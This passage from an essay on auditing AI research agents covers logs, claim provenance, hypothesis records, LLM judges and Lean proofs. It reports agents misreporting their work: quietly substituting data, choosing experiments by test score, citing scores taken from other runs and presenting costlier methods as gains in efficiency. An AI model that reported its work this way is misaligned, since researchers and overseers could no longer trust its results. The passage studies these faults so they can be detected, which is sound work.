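Writing down more of the method also helps. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's original figure. But those agents no longer had to decide how to approach the question, which is a research agent's main purpose. Another laboratory could test ripasudil using the same beads, dose and timing as Robin's developers, but a second run of Robin might propose a different drug.

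## What the record of the work lets an auditor check

Software can save every message, command and result of a research agent, whereas a scientist's notebook contains only what the scientist chose to write down. Such a log may make agents easier to audit than people, but an auditor also needs a link from each claim to its evidence and a true account of why the agent acted as it did.

In the invented example, a chemistry agent raised a yield to 74 percent by adding an ingredient gradually. A complete log lists every command to the robot and every measurement, so an auditor can count the runs and see which ones the report left out. If the report also links the 74 percent to the measurement of the flask it came from, the auditor can check that figure without reading thousands of lines. The base model wrote in the trace that it made the change because of the extra peak, but it might have made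 the same change without the peak.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, describe a case in which the logs were not enough to explain an agent's claim. The AI Scientist was trying to train a neural network more efficiently. Its new method was more accurate but needed 23 percent more computation and 18 percent more time, yet the agent's paper presented it as an improvement in efficiency. Outside evaluators spent hours going through the code and logs to work out what had happened. The logs recorded what the agent ran, but not why it treated higher accuracy as greater efficiency.

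### Four traps for two agents

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four kinds of bad practice. The agents had to train a classifier to sort strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as whether a string has exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The researchers invented the task so that the base models could not have seen it in training.

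The first trap tested whether the agents would choose easy datasets, which make a method look better. They could choose four of 20 datasets, which had random names and varied in difficulty. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47 percent of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18 percent when it could not. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy data. In 82 percent of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list, however the list was ordered.

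Data leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into training, which inflates the score. To detect it, the team secretly flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels. A classifier that has learned the true rule will get those cases wrong, so a legitimate score should not exceed about 80 or 70 percent. Neither agent looked at the test data in its 20 runs, but some scores were still too high. In five runs, The AI Scientist v2 replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated, and four of these runs gave accuracies between 97 and 100 percent. Its papers sometimes did not mention the substitution. Agent Laboratory also substituted data in two runs and did not disclose it in either.

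For the third trap, the researchers defined two equally valid scores, one giving more weight to strings with many different shapes and the other to strings with many colours. They then corrupted the test labels so that one score came out lower. An agent choosing scores to improve its apparent results would report the higher one, but neither agent did this consistently. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape score in all 20 runs where the instructions listed that score first, and usually reported both when the colour score was listed first. The AI Scientist v2 reported some other measure instead of either score in 16 of 40 runs.

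The clearest fault was selective reporting. Both agents run many experiments and have a language model pick the most promising. Researchers should make this choice using validation data and keep the test data for one final measurement. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments that ranked the same on training, validation and test data, then reversed only the test results. The agents' choices changed when they should have stayed the same.

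| Experiment chosen in 200 trials | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation, original test results | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best on training and validation, reversed test results | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation, original test results | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst on training and validation, reversed test results | 10.0% | 49.0% |

When the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the highest test score, the AI Scientist v2 chose it about half the time. If an agent picks the result with the highest of many test scores, that score is partly luck, and readers can't tell this from a paper that reports only that result.

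### What an auditor gains from logs and code

Luo and colleagues then measured how well a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The model received either the paper alone or the paper with its code and logs.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with code and logs | Faults detected, with code and logs | False alarms, with code and logs |
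|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of test data | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |

The paper alone was almost useless for detecting faults, but the extra material helped with every one. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every agent-produced paper.

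The leakage result probably overstates how much the record of the work helps an auditor. The agents had not leaked any data, so the researchers edited the code to put the test data into the training set and changed the logs to match. They do not describe changing the papers. If the papers stayed the same, they contained no sign of the leak, and the model could only guess. The logs recorded the leak accurately. Real leaks can be harder to spot, as when one scan of a patient ends up in the training set and another in the test set.

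The test also had far more faulty projects than an auditor would probably encounter. Suppose 10 percent of 1,000 projects leak data, and the detector works as well as it did in the test:

| | 100 projects with a leak | 900 projects without |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 83 | 198 |
| Not flagged | 17 | 702 |

The probability that a flagged project has a leak is

(0.10 × 0.83) / (0.10 × 0.83 + 0.90 × 0.22) = 0.30

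Seven in ten accusations would therefore be false, but the detector is still useful for deciding which projects to examine. A person who examined all 281 flagged projects would find 83 of the 100 leaks, while 281 projects chosen at random would include about 28. Given only the paper, the detector caught 47 percent of leaks and falsely flagged 56 percent of sound projects. It would flag 551 of the 1,000 projects, and only 8.5 percent of those would have a leak, slightly worse than the 10 percent expected from picking at random.

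### Claim-level provenance

Rasheed and colleagues argue that agents should record the evidence for each claim as they work, so that nobody has to reconstruct it from a log. Their proposed record is a graph of sources, reasoning steps and claims. Labelled arrows show whether one item supports, contradicts or refines another. They propose four measures:

- Coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to sources.
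- Soundness is the share of citations whose source really supports the claim.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

In one illustration, an agent investigates whether language models answer more accurately when they can look things up. Its report concludes that this helps models of every size, although one of its four sources found that a large model did slightly better without it. Only one of the report's three claims can be traced all the way to its evidence, only one of its four citations is sound, and it mentions neither of two conflicts in the evidence. A better report limits the claim to small models and mentions the exception.

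The fourth measure is the most useful addition, because a record that takes as long to check as the research took to do is not much help. But the paper is a position paper and does not test the measures on a working agent. The measure of contradictions counts only conflicts among the sources the agent retrieved, so an agent that never finds a conflicting paper can get a perfect score. To measure soundness, a person or another model must judge whether a passage supports a claim. The reasoning steps in the graph would still be text written by the agent, and they may not be the real cause of its conclusion.

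Other designs make such checks part of the research process. *EviGraph* (2026) describes an agent that inspects and repairs chains of evidence as it works. *AutoResearch* (2026), which shares a name with Karpathy's scheme, treats the output of an experiment as evidence for a claim only after independent verification. Whether a result counts as valid then depends on how well it is supported, not on whether it is positive.

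### Google's chain of evidence

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google research agent of the same name, in which each claim needs a chain of evidence suited to its type. A citation must match a real paper, a number must match a recorded output, and a description of a method must match the code. A conclusion must follow from other claims that meet these standards.

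The agent takes its references from a scholarly database instead of the base model's memory. Before writing the paper, it drafts an outline that tags every factual claim with a source, such as a line in the experimental log. A program confirms that each source exists and that the main score is right. A language model then checks for exaggeration and unfair comparisons, and a final check compares each claim in the finished draft with its source.

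Meng and colleagues audited 75 papers, 15 from ScientistOne and 15 from each of four other agents, on five problems in computer systems. All the agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team reran the code, looked up the references, and had language models check whether the code broke the task's rules or differed from the method in the paper. They excluded one problem, with three papers per agent, from the score check because its score depended on the machine's speed.

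| Agent | Score confirmed | Code broke the rules | References that don't exist | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

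A reader could easily miss many of these failures. One paper by The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 25.39 when its code scored 22.79, because the agent had taken the number from a different experiment. An AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 for a metric that ranges from 0 to 1. Its baseline score was on the same wrong scale, so the paper was internally consistent. Another AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score within 3 percent of the correct one but described an algorithm that was not in the code.

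The comparison is not entirely fair to The AI Scientist v2, which was designed for machine-learning experiments. Meng and colleagues attribute most of its rule violations, and some of the mismatches between method and code, to how they had to adapt it. They also designed both ScientistOne and the audit, so ScientistOne's good results on the audit's criteria are not surprising.

ScientistOne's work can contain errors despite its perfect audit scores. In one run, its code moved values into the wrong columns of a table, which raised the run's score because the evaluator did not check for this. Only one of five AI judges objected, so the audit recorded no violation. The reference check establishes only that a cited paper exists, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a real paper may not support the claim that cites it. A separate check found that 627 of 639 numbers in ScientistOne's papers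 matched the experimental log, but it allowed a difference of 5 percent, so a score of 90 in the log could appear as 94 in the paper and still count as a match.

A traceable paper can still be poor, because tracing each number to its source does not show whether the agent ran the right experiment. An automated reviewer recommended accepting only six of ScientistOne's 15 papers, although that was more than for any other agent. Across all five agents, it complained most often about missing comparisons with published methods and a lack of tests on complete systems.

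### A record of changing beliefs

The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, from *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, records how evidence affects an agent's hypotheses. Each hypothesis has its own log, which includes the probability the agent assigns to that hypothesis. The agent can change the probability only by attaching a piece of evidence and a written reason. It can declare a hypothesis supported if the probability is 0.8 or above, and refuted if it is 0.2 or below.

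Nobody can edit or delete an entry through the protocol. Each entry also gets a hash, a short code that the software calculates from the entry and the previous hash:

hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

Changing an old entry would change every later hash, so an auditor who has a copy of the latest hash can detect tampering. This protects the record after the agent has written it, but an entry that was false when written also gets a valid hash.

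An agent built on GPT-5.5 investigated which crystal structures a predictive model favours, and why. In one run it proposed 16 hypotheses and settled or shelved all of them. In another task, it gave a probability of 0.45 to the hypothesis that differences in size and bonding can make two metals alternate in a crystal. After two tests, it raised this to 0.83. An auditor can check whether the test results justify this increase. The odds rose about sixfold, from 0.45/0.55 to 0.83/0.17, so the two results together should be about six times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false.

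The agent chooses the new probability itself, rather than the protocol calculating it, and for calculations and analyses the agent also certifies that the evidence is trustworthy. None of the hypotheses that started with a probability above 0.7 was later overturned. The agent may have given high probabilities only to good hypotheses, or it may not have tested those hypotheses hard enough. Hypotheses that combined earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support.

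The record is also only as complete as the agent makes it. In one run, an agent built on the older GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached the results to any of them. An auditor would find the calculations in the ordinary log but not which hypothesis they were meant to test. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* suggests having programs or an independent agent check the evidence, which the protocol's structure would make fairly easy.

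### A genuine reference to the wrong test

Such a checker is in development for DREAMS, a system that runs materials simulations. University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* describes how the system records every tool result with a unique reference, its settings and the results it came from. People mark the settings that matter most, and the agent must cite an earlier result for each. A program can then confirm that the cited result exists and contains the same value. This catches a number the agent made up, but not a real number copied from the wrong place.

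Two settings in these simulations are the energy cutoff, which limits how much fine detail the calculation includes, and the k-points, which determine how densely it samples the possible states of the electrons. The agent chooses each one by raising it until the result stops changing. If the agent cites the energy-cutoff test as the source for its k-points, the values can match exactly, because that test must have used some number of k-points. But the test never varied the k-points, so it can't show whether there are enough of them.

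DREAMS leaves this question to a judge, which is another language model. The developers tested five models as the judge on 145 cases, of which 83 were deliberate fakes and 62 were legitimate. They report these results for three of the models:

| Judge | Fakes approved, of 83 | Legitimate cases flagged, of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 8 |

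If 10 percent of 1,000 results were fake, Fable 5's error rates would give about 96 correct alarms and 15 false ones, a much better ratio than in the leakage example. But those error rates come from cases that the developers also used to tune the judge's rules, so the judge may do worse on new cases. Checking also adds computation. In one run, the judge accounted for about a tenth of all the text that the models processed.

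### What the log leaves out

An accurate log of a published run can still mislead because it leaves out relevant events outside the run, such as other runs that the researcher deleted. DREAMS specifies in advance which results a report must include, which makes it harder to drop an inconvenient number within a run. To stop researchers from discarding whole runs, someone else would have to keep a list of every run, or the researcher would have to register the plan beforehand.

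In a laboratory, the log records the information the software received about a sample. If someone swaps two tubes before the robot reads their labels, every later entry will describe the wrong sample, however detailed the entry is. The yeast system that Brunnsåker and colleagues built links its hypotheses, plans and measurements in a graph database, but after such a swap those links would connect a result to the wrong strain. Finding the mistake requires going back to the tube or repeating the experiment.

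An agent may also record false reasons without intending to deceive. DREAMS requires two or three sentences of justification for every setting, which exposes some mistakes, but a plausible justification may not describe what influenced the choice. An auditor can test this better by changing the evidence and seeing whether the answer changes, as in evidence-grounded accuracy. This test is easier to run on agents than on people, because an auditor can restart an agent with one measurement removed, whereas a scientist cannot forget a measurement they have already seen.

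### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, an auditor may not need the log. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, lets people write a theorem and its proof as code that a computer can check. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in the field, because no researcher can personally verify every result.

Only a small part of Lean, a program called the kernel, has to be right. Freer and Subramanian (2026), *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, treats the kernel as trusted and the proofs it checks as untrusted. The kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. The check is the same whether the proof came from a careful mathematician, a confused agent or a lucky guess. Proofs can also be exported for other programs to check, as Lean's creator notes in de Moura (2026),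 *Lean*. He gives the example of two mathematicians, Alexeev and Mixon, who resolved a problem with a $1,000 prize and had ChatGPT "vibe code" the formal proof, which doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. The proof is correct, but a reader who overlooks the definition will misunderstand the theorem. Checking one statement and its definitions usually takes much less work than checking a long proof, so this comes close to the low-effort verification that Rasheed and colleagues want.

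On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 45 percent came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project, which promotes formal proof among mathematicians. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts, and that the other two relied on that manuscript's construction. The proof checker Lean would have rejected a complete formal version of the argument at the faulty step. Because one sign error led to three withdrawals, the episode also shows the value of recording which results depend on which.

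OpenAI had been more thorough with an earlier set of ten results, which its Astra model found using roughly $2,000 of computation. The company's announcement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, says that people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts and that the model then formalised the results. Mathematicians have to read the arguments themselves in the October manuscripts that have no proof code.

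### Why experiments have no proof checker

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to obtain the 372 sets of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The failed attempts are evidence of how capable the model is, but they don't affect whether a given proof is correct. In an experimental science, they would matter a great deal for judging a result. If an agent tested 4,000 useless drugs and accepted any result that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time, it would report about 200 of them as effective. To judge any one of those reports, a reader would need to know about the 3,800 drugs that showed no effect.

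A proof also contains everything needed to check it, whereas an experiment depends on facts about the world. A program can confirm that 74 percent follows from the numbers in a file, but not that the flask contained the right compound. Even perfect measurements don't prove a general conclusion, because another explanation may fit them equally well, as the kinase explanation did for Adam's growth data.

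*Autonomous Research Agents* argues that automated discovery is trustworthy when something other than the model's own judgement decides what counts as success. It gives the example of the early robot scientists, which kept or rejected hypotheses according to how real yeast grew. It also cites the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, who found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. An experiment is a much better check than self-evaluation, but someone still has to interpret the result, and A-Lab's results were misinterpreted. To show this, its critics needed the raw diffraction patterns, which they had to reconstruct from published plots, but they did not need to know why the algorithm had chosen each recipe.
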